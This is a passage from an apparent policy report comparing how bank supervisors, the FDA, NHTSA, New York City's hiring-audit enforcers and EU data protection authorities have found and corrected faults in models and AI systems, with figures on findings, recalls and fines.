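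SR 11-7 had been in force since April 2011, so the bank already had guidance calling for the rigorous, independent check that might have caught the error. The legal case rested on unsafe or unsound practices, not on a breach of that guidance. In January 2013 the OCC ordered JPMorgan to correct these practices, which included poor model risk management, weak oversight of trading and unreliable valuations. The Federal Reserve issued its own order. In September the OCC fined the bank $300 million and the Federal Reserve fined it $200 million. With fines from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the total was about $920 million.

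Supervisors can therefore punish a failure of model controls severely without a binding rule on models. But the fines came after the losses and also covered misvalued positions and poor disclosure, so nobody can say how much of the $920 million was for the failure of model controls.

Today's rule would make early action harder. An examiner who found the spreadsheet in January 2012 could have demanded a correction because the practice was unsound. Under the rule in force since November 2026, an OCC or FDIC examiner would also have to show that material harm could reasonably be expected, at a bank that earned $21.3 billion in 2012. The threshold is lower for larger and more complex banks, but the examiner would still need to understand the size of the trading position as well as the fault in the formula.

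### What the ECB found in banks' internal models

The ECB began its review in 2016 because supervisors suspected that banks' models were producing different capital requirements for similar risks. A capital requirement is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total of its loans and other assets with riskier ones given more weight. A model that understates risk shrinks this total and lets the bank hold less capital. Internal models still produced about 60 percent of large banks' risk-weighted assets for credit risk in June 2024, according to the ECB (2025).

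The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 findings from 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. About 30 percent were of high severity, graded F3 or F4. The investigations covered nearly all the approved models for trading risks, but only the most important credit models.

| What the investigators checked | How often they reported at least one high-severity finding |
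|---|---|
| Chance of default, loans to households and small firms | 67% of investigations |
| Loss after a default, loans to households and small firms | 95% of investigations that covered it |
| Default and loss estimates for larger companies, banks and specialised lending | 96% of investigations |
| Value at risk in trading | About 60% of investigations |
| Sudden defaults and downgrades in trading portfolios | Just over 80% of banks using such models |

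One common error was in how banks estimated the chance of default. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires a bank to average the annual default rates of past years, but some banks instead divided all the defaults by all the borrowers. The ECB gives the example of a bank whose loan book grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years, while its annual default rate falls from 5.0 to 2.3 percent. The seven annual rates average 3.1 percent, but dividing all 280 defaults by all 10,300 borrowers gives 2.7 percent, because the larger, better years count for more. The error makes the borrowers look more than a tenth safer than they are. Because the regulation specifies the method, an investigator could show the error with arithmetic and order the bank to correct it.

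The ECB noticed the same pattern across the project. It more often ordered banks to change a model where the regulation was prescriptive, as on default rates, and more often required them to document, analyse or justify their choices where they were free to design their own methods. The supervisor therefore had firmer remedies as well as easier tests where the rules were precise.

The ECB also linked capital requirements to faults that could not be directly quantified. For trading models, it counted each bank's unresolved findings, weighed their severity and turned the result into an addition to the multiplier that scales the bank's capital requirement. The multiplier on value at risk started at 3, and 30 banks received an average addition of 0.63. Compared with their previous additions, about half the banks saw an increase, while others saw a reduction or no change.

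### What the review did to capital

The ECB followed up with 253 binding decisions, some still in preparation when it reported. Nearly three-quarters contained at least one limitation on the use of a model. A quarter of the corrections were due within a year, and more than 40 percent within 12 to 18 months. When a fault made a bank's capital requirement too low, the ECB acted immediately, for example by imposing a limitation.

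The ECB estimated that limitations and approved model changes would raise risk-weighted assets by 12 percent, or about €275 billion, for the models investigated. Market risk accounted for only €11 billion of this, according to the Risk.net article *ECB’s Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks’ market risk models*.

The effect on banks' capital ratios was moderate. The main ratio, which divides a bank's highest-quality capital (mostly shareholders' equity) by its risk-weighted assets, fell by 0.71 percentage points on average and by 0.51 points at the median bank. For example, a bank with €14 billion of such capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 14 percent. If the ECB's decisions raise those assets to €105 billion, the ratio falls to 13.3 percent. The bank has lost no money, but it has less room to lend or pay dividends.

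Not all of the more than 5,800 findings were breaches of clear rules. The ECB acknowledged that some arose because national supervisors had understood the requirements differently, or because nobody had explained them clearly. Others concerned draft standards not yet in force. The ECB concluded that banks could go on using internal models if they made the required corrections.

The results are also weak evidence about AI. The investigators examined mostly conventional statistical models of defaults, losses and trading risk, and the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide only in 2025. The findings show that a supervisor with binding rules, access and trained staff could correct faults in complicated models. They do not show whether the same methods would work as well on a model the bank struggles to explain.

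The high rate of serious findings suggests that binding law alone does not ensure sound models. Most of the credit models had serious faults when investigators arrived, even though the banks already had permission to use their models and the Capital Requirements Regulation had applied since 2014. The law gave the ECB the power to order corrections, but banks made many of them only after a large and deliberate inspection programme.

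### Model investigations since 2021

The ECB has kept investigating banks' models, mostly at the banks' own request. PwC Legal counted 78 model investigations launched in 2024, which found weaknesses in how banks quantified risk and in their computer systems. CeFPro Connect, a trade publisher, reported 74 on-site investigations in 2025, about 90 percent triggered by a new model or a material change. None of these figures separates machine learning from older methods.

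The ECB said in *Supervision of internal models evolves with regulatory developments* (2025) that it would start more investigations on its own initiative but saw no need for another review on the scale of the first. The number of rating systems at banks fell by 18 percent between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, mainly because banks adopted simpler methods for small portfolios. The share of exposures covered by models fell by much less. The smaller number of models may be one lasting effect of close supervision, since the ECB had encouraged banks to drop models they could not easily maintain.

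The ECB has since relaxed some of its checks. Since July 2025 banks have been able to close F1 and F2 findings themselves if they keep the evidence for five years and accept spot checks, according to Grant Thornton's *Future of internal models*. In March 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it would assess changes to credit-risk models after banks introduce them instead of before. Zawya's *ECB to speed up approval of banks' capital risk model changes* reports that this will start on 1 October 2026 and that fewer changes will lead to an on-site review. Banks still legally need the ECB's approval for internal models, but a faulty change could now affect a bank's capital figures for some time before a supervisor examines it.

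### The American record on AI

The best public American figures on AI come from GAO's May 2025 report on financial services. The OCC had issued 17 matters requiring attention on AI since fiscal year 2020, about three a year across all the banks it supervises. GAO did not describe the faults or report how many the banks had corrected, and its list of actions has no figure for the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

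The OCC also reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023 and issued no matters requiring attention. Many of the banks managed their AI models satisfactorily, but some classified AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent checks and looser governance. The OCC recommended that banks also consider risks to their reputation, compliance and operations when they rate a model. The seven banks provided only limited information about how they tested for bias.

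A bank's own risk rating can affect what its supervisor sees, because a model rated low-risk gets less testing, and less testing leaves fewer recorded problems for an examiner to find. The banks gave reasons for their ratings, and the OCC was evidently not worried enough to demand corrections. But its recommendations had no deadline, so the review created no public obligation for any of the seven banks to change a rating.

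The other agencies acted under laws with different aims:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took six AI-related enforcement actions from 2020, including the one over frozen accounts. All six were consent orders under consumer law.
- The SEC brought at least eight AI-related actions in 2023 and 2024. Some accused firms of making false or misleading statements about their use of AI. In such cases, the offence was misleading investors, whatever the quality of the firm's models.
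- The National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions (member-owned lenders), issued one AI-related finding through an informal action called a document of resolution. It also sent a letter to a credit union whose AI program approved loans instantly without traditional checks such as verifying income.

In 2023 the SEC examined the AI disclosures and governance of about 30 investment advisers. Most had no comprehensive AI policies, and several had misrepresented how they used AI. The SEC chose the advisers partly to identify candidates for closer examination, so the results may not be typical of the industry.

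GAO found the credit union regulator's guidance on models too limited in scope and detail, and recommended expanding it. In March 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open because the regulator had launched a web page of AI resources but had not written the detailed guidance.

### Comparing the two records

Euro-area and American bank supervisors both had banking rules before a general AI law, but their results differed most clearly in what happened after they found a fault. The ECB could attach a binding deadline and extra capital requirements to its findings, and it reported the combined effect in euros. The American agencies could also demand corrections, but under guidance they first had to link each fault to a risk or a breach of other law. By the time they issued a formal order over a model, in the JPMorgan case, the bank had already lost billions of dollars.

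The number of findings is weak evidence of which supervisor was stricter. The ECB's 5,800 findings come from a special project on conventional models and include minor faults, while the OCC's 17 cover only AI faults serious enough for a formal notice. American rules have also long required approval before a bank uses an internal model to calculate capital for trading risks. The two systems therefore differ most in legal force for models with no role in capital, such as a scoring program used only to approve loans. The ECB's review did not cover those models.

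The two records slightly favour the view that supervisory power matters more than order. If starting early with sector rules were enough, the two systems should have produced similar controls, but the ECB's measures were firmer, at least for capital models. The ECB had both binding law and a dedicated project with a common method, so it is impossible to tell from its results how much the law alone contributed. The OCC's review of seven banks, the nearest American equivalent for AI, was far smaller.

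Britain adds little to the comparison so far. The Prudential Regulation Authority's model principles took effect only in May 2024, and the regulator has published no count of findings comparable with the ECB's. If it reported how many banks had met their own correction plans, Britain would be a useful third case, because the principles are not binding but make a named senior manager responsible.

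### What confidentiality hides

Banks may be more open with examiners if depositors and rivals won't see what they admit, and publishing a fault in a fraud filter could help criminals exploit it. But when findings are private, outsiders cannot tell whether a low number of findings reflects good controls, few inspections or a reluctance to write problems down.

The American figures are consistent with all three explanations. Large banks have had model inventories and validation teams for years, and the OCC found many of them satisfactory. Examiners also typically look at AI only when their planning identifies it as relevant. In the seven-bank review, the OCC issued some of its concerns as recommendations, which a count of formal notices would miss. The ECB's review suggests that inspection effort is a large part of the explanation, because most of its investigations of credit models found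 serious faults in models that banks had been using with permission.

To distinguish between the explanations, it would help to know how many AI models examiners looked at, how many findings they made for each, how serious the findings were, and how many the banks corrected on time. The ECB has published much of this for its own review, in totals that don't name banks, and American agencies could do the same.

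Even complete figures would not settle whether the controls work. The ECB acknowledged in its annual report for 2025 that the results of supervision may not show up directly in data, may take time to appear and may depend on events outside a supervisor's control. For example, a bank with poor models can still avoid losses if the economy is strong.

Counts of US supervisory findings will soon be even harder to interpret. In February 2026 the head of the OCC told bank chief executives that the agency was reviewing its outstanding matters requiring attention with a focus on material harm and material financial risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). The FDIC is ending two older types of finding and will either convert or close the outstanding ones, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. These changes could sharply reduce the total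 even if no bank improves its models. GAO's 17 notices predate them, so a lower figure in a future report would not show that banks had become better at controlling AI.

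## Sector rules in medicine, road vehicles and hiring

Bank examiners can ask for a model's file even if the bank has reported no problem with it. American regulators of medical devices, road vehicles and hiring software depend much more on what companies tell them. Each of these three sectors had AI rules, or an authority with power over AI products, before Congress had passed any general AI law. Because the order was the same in all three, it cannot explain why their controls differ so much.

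### How an AI device reaches American hospitals

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the market until its manufacturer submits evidence about it. Nearly all AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer picks a similar device already on sale, known as the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. New types of device that pose low or moderate risk go through the De Novo process, in which the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The riskiest devices need full approval, usually based on clinical trials.

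Suppose a company builds a program that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. To get clearance, the company might compare the program's results with radiologists' readings of several hundred stored X-rays and show that the program does as well as the predicate. The company does not have to test it on new patients. The predicate may have had little clinical testing either, so the same gap in evidence can pass from one device to the next. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* highlights this problem.

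The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and about three-quarters of them were for radiology. A year earlier the list had 1,451 entries, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None of the devices uses generative AI.

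Manufacturers often want to retrain an AI program after they start selling it, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan removes that step because the manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and the FDA authorises them in advance, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. It issued a newer version on 18 August 2025, which National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) treats as the final one.

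In a plan, the company lists the changes it intends to make, describes how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. For the X-ray program, a plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, provided the new version finds at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one on a fixed set of test images, with no more false alarms. If the new version failed that test, the company could not release it under the plan.

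The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan becomes part of the device's clearance, so a company that departs from it risks selling an unauthorised device. An FDA investigator can therefore compare the test records with a pass mark that the company proposed and the agency accepted before the change. Under the American guidance on models, banks do not need a regulator's agreement to the limits they set.

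### Recalls of AI devices

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and they start most recalls themselves. A recall often means the company corrects the software while hospitals keep using the device.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 percent, accounted for 182 recalls, counting each device in each recall separately. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, with 109 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices, and 108 of the 182 were still unresolved when the study ended. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices with no reported clinical validation,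 after adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty.

A later study made that link less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43 of them.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
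|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The gap in the table is wide, but devices that combine software with hardware were also recalled far more often than stand-alone software (12.1 percent against 2.1 percent). Using a statistical model to allow for such differences, the researchers estimated that a typical radiology device with no safety reports had a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study (plausible range about 1.6 to 17 percent) and 3.7 percent with one (about 1.2 to 13 percent). The ranges overlap almost completely. Lee and colleagues adjusted for whether the manufacturer was a listed company, which was strongly linked to recalls, but not for whether the device included hardware, so the two studies' results may reflect different effects.

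Even published clinical studies often include little detail. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covered the same number of devices, found a reported clinical study for 13 of the 43 recalled devices, and details of the study's design for four of those 13.

The reporting system also misses problems. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse event database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. A doctor may not notice that a program has missed a collapsed lung, and may blame the image or the patient's condition instead. The recalls show that the FDA's system produces corrections, but they are a poor guide to how many faults remain in devices that have not been recalled.

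### Crash reports and defect investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has no equivalent of FDA clearance. Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal standard specifies how well an automated system must drive. The agency relies on a general law that requires companies to recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, a test about as vague as the loosest wording in the banking texts.

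An investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA asks the company for data on crashes and complaints. If the evidence looks serious, engineers analyse the system in more depth. The agency can then ask for a recall and, if the company refuses, order one. Companies usually announce a recall before the agency orders it.

These rules work only if NHTSA learns about crashes. According to NHTSA, timely crash notices before 2021 were limited and inconsistent across manufacturers. Its 2021 Standing General Order covers Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, a company must report a crash if the technology was on at any point in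 the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.

The reports do not allow a fair ranking of manufacturers, because a company whose cars send it crash data automatically will learn of far more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. The reports do give investigators a starting point, and four recalls show how the system has worked.

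| Company and date | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | After some collisions, the robotaxi could try to pull over when it should have stayed still |
| Tesla, December 2023 | About 2.03 million | Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Robotaxis could hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Robotaxis could pass stopped school buses |

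The Tesla recall came more than two years after NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, following a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The agency eventually linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent its cars a software update with more warnings. In April 2024 the agency opened a second investigation into whether the update was enough, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

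The Cruise case tested the reporting duty. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. The agency fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 and required it to report in more detail. California's motor vehicle department, which licenses driverless cars, had suspended Cruise's permit within weeks of the crash, but NHTSA had no licensing power and had to wait for a recall or a breach of the order.

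Crash reports can miss faults like the one behind the school bus recall, because a robotaxi that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone has caused no reportable crash. Outsiders noticed this fault because it happened on public roads. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025 after media reports of a Waymo vehicle passing a bus in Atlanta, and a Texas school district supplied further cases from cameras on its buses.

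The order was due to expire in April 2026. NHTSA planned to make it a permanent rule, and in a 2026 statement to the White House budget office it argued for continuing to collect the reports. In the meantime, the most useful source of evidence about automated driving has depended on an order that the agency has to keep renewing.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is more precise than the defect law. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool, such as software that ranks job applicants, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

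The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group, and combinations of the two. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one.

| Group | Applicants | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 30 ÷ 30 = 1.00 |
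| Women | 300 | 75 | 25% | 25 ÷ 30 = 0.83 |

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. In this example the women's ratio is slightly above 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose ratio is 0.4 complies with the law if it publishes the figure, although it may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

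The ratio can also mislead when data are missing. Suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex and the tool moved 10 of them forward. If they were all women, the women's rate would be 85 out of 400, or 21 percent, and their ratio would fall to 0.71. If they were all men, it would rise to 0.96. The auditor cannot tell which is right. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 bias audits. Most of them reported ratios consistent with the four-fifths rule, but many of the tools could breach it once missing data were taken into account.

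Merging the data from several jobs can also hide bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool moves forward 50 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 50 women for the second. In each job, the group selected less often has a ratio of 0.6. Added together, 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women go forward, so the published ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for a worked example that appears to merge all the data, even from different employers.

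### Who published an audit

In the largest early study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits in October and November 2023. They searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

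The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two companies can therefore use the same software, and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and does not have to tell anyone if it concludes that the law does not. A missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, uses one in a way the law does not cover, or is breaking the law. The researchers named this uncertainty "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

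Employers also have a reason to keep bad results to themselves. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools would fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The fine for withholding an audit is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published low ratio could help an applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case. A company's lawyers might reasonably prefer to risk the fine, especially if enforcement is unlikely.

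### How the city enforced the law

Researchers outside government could not see the city's own files, but the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, could. The audit, published in December 2025, covered the first two years of enforcement and called the city's system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main figures:

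- Auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department responsible.
- The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential breaches.
- Reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

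The second of these findings matters most for testability. The department and the auditors applied the same rule to the same public documents and reached very different results. At least some of the requirements were clear enough for an outsider to apply, but the enforcers had not learned how. The 32 companies were also the easy cases, since they had already published something. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department had taken the companies' names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union.

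Vilda Vera Mayuga, the department's commissioner at the time, had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it. She also said that it had received few complaints. But rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, and the Comptroller's test calls suggest that many complaints would not have reached the department.

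Accounts differ on whether the department could have acted without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says the department has no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading deserves more weight because its staff examined the department's legal position and procedures directly. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding possible breaches other than through complaints, or to fully investigate those the auditors had found, and argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That argument is hard to accept because the department had done little to look for such evidence.

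Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and his early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscriptions and worker protection.

### Why the clearest rule had the weakest enforcement

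The three authorities had very different means of finding out about a problem and acting on it.

| | FDA | NHTSA | New York City's department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before use | Agency reviews the evidence | None | Employer hires an auditor |
| Duty to report to the authority | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Specified crashes | None |
| Usual result of a fault | Recall, often a software correction | Recall, often a software update | Rarely any action |
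| What the other two lacked | Power to keep a product off the market | Automatic notice of serious crashes, with AI use recorded | A published measure of how the tool treats different groups |

Breaches of Local Law 144 are the easiest to check for. An inspector who knows that an employer uses a covered tool only has to see whether the employer's website has an audit less than a year old. But a precise rule is much less effective if the authority cannot tell which companies it applies to. NHTSA has to argue about what counts as an unreasonable risk, yet it has secured recalls of more than two million vehicles. It receives crash reports and has engineers who can study them, and companies know that it can order a recall.

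This result supports the view that supervisory power matters more than whether sector rules come before a general law. It also weakens the argument that sector rules can rely on existing supervisors, since some sectors have none and writing a rule does not create one. The FDA and NHTSA had regulated medical devices and cars for decades, but New York had no hiring regulator, so the council assigned a consumer protection agency to enforce its law. Colorado did not have this problem with its insurance rules because it already had an insurance commissioner.

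Part of the difference comes from how visible the harm is. A crash leaves wreckage, witnesses and often a police report, while an applicant rejected by software sees the same email as any other rejected applicant. Even a well-staffed agency would have more trouble finding unfair hiring tools than faulty cars, so the comparison probably overstates how much of New York's failure was the department's fault.

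A duty to report could make up for some of this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository of audits. The city could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool and, if it thinks the law does not apply, to explain why. The department's extra staff can check published audits, but without these declarations they would have to work out which other employers should have published one.

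## What general laws have enforced against high-risk systems

New York City's hiring law covers one use of software, and an agency that knew little about the subject enforces it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data, and experienced data protection authorities enforce it. The GDPR sets no rules for how to test a model, but one of its articles restricts decisions that software makes about people in any industry. It has applied since 2018, so it has a much longer record on high-risk uses such as credit and work than the EU's AI Act or South Korea's AI Basic Act.

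### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

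Because of the word "solely," a company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes and then arguing that a person made the decision. New York's law has a similar weakness, because it covers only tools that largely determine the outcome, and each employer decides whether its tools meet that description.

European judges have narrowed this way out. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard claims from drivers whom Uber had dismissed with the help of algorithms. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the London barristers at Fountain Court Chambers. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 draft guidance also calls for reviewers with real authority to overrule the software, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million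 euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), an article in the marketing trade press.

### What the Court of Justice decided about credit scores

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

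In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's position because it would have left nobody who had to explain the score. SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it made no decision, and the lender could not have explained a model it had never seen. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so a company needs one of the exceptions to produce scores of this kind.

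The ruling supports the European Commission's argument that a general law can cover every company in the chain behind a decision. Bank supervisors' rules on models bind banks but not SCHUFA, which is not a bank. The test still requires judgement, because the court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender counts as drawing on it "strongly". The court also left open whether German law provides the necessary exception, which the German court seriously doubted because the national statute regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

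A second ruling covered what a company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, handing over the algorithm is not enough, and the company must describe its procedure so that customers can understand which of their data it used and how. The judges suggested telling the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

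The judges' suggestion comes close to a testable control. A bank could tell a declined applicant that its model would have approved her with €300 more in monthly income, and an examiner could test that claim by rerunning the model with the higher income. But the court said only that such an explanation could be appropriate, so a company may choose another form that is harder to check.

National authorities and courts have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled some automated credit scoring unlawful in September 2025, and that a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores that November. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. The CJEU ruling itself came more than five years after OQ complained in October 2018.

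### Fines over gig work and benefits

Uber received the largest of the fines for automated decisions. In 2020 a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. It found that Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low, without a person looking at the decisions first. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the system.

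Uber disputes much of this. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that Uber denies ever automating permanent removals and says fraud suspensions were usually brief. Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority could have fined Uber up to about €1.78 billion, because the GDPR allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority says Uber has stopped the violations.

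Drivers who sued Uber themselves got a result sooner. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling on dismissals, and ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023)). The general law therefore gave drivers a remedy that did not require waiting for a regulator, though they still needed an organisation willing to support the case.

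Italy's data protection authority has fined the food-delivery company Foodinho, which runs the Glovo platform there, twice. The first fine, in June 2021, was €2.6 million for several breaches, including a lack of safeguards for riders affected by automated decisions. A Milan court annulled it because it came to 7.29 percent of Foodinho's turnover, above the 4 percent limit. Italy's highest court overturned that ruling in September 2023 and sent the case back for a new decision. As Resta (2023) explains in *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*, the GDPR sets the maximum for such breaches at €20 million or 4 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and Foodinho's was about €36 million.

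By then the authority was investigating Foodinho again. After a rider died while making a delivery, it opened a case on its own initiative and sent a specialist unit of the finance police to inspect the company in December 2022 and early 2023, according to its second decision, Garante Privacy (2024). This time it fined the company €5 million over the data of more than 35,000 riders. Until August 2023 the app had tracked riders even when they had closed it. A suspended rider received an automatic message and had no way to contest the suspension, although the authority had penalised missing safeguards in 2021. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches* reports that the company chose to pay a reduced sum rather than contest the measures, and that the authority gave it 150 days instead of 60 to make most of the changes.

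The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more harm but led to a smaller fine. The Dutch tax administration wrongly demanded repayments from tens of thousands of parents in the 2010s and drove many into financial ruin. Its automated risk assessment treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and the finance ministry accepted the fine and deleted its database on dual nationality (*Dutch government to pay million Euro fine over racist data discrimination*). The cabinet had resigned over the scandal almost a year earlier. The authority also fined the tax administration €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist, including €1 million for lacking a legal basis, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud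 ‘black list’*. Both cases rested on the GDPR's general principles, not Article 22.

### How reliable the GDPR's record is

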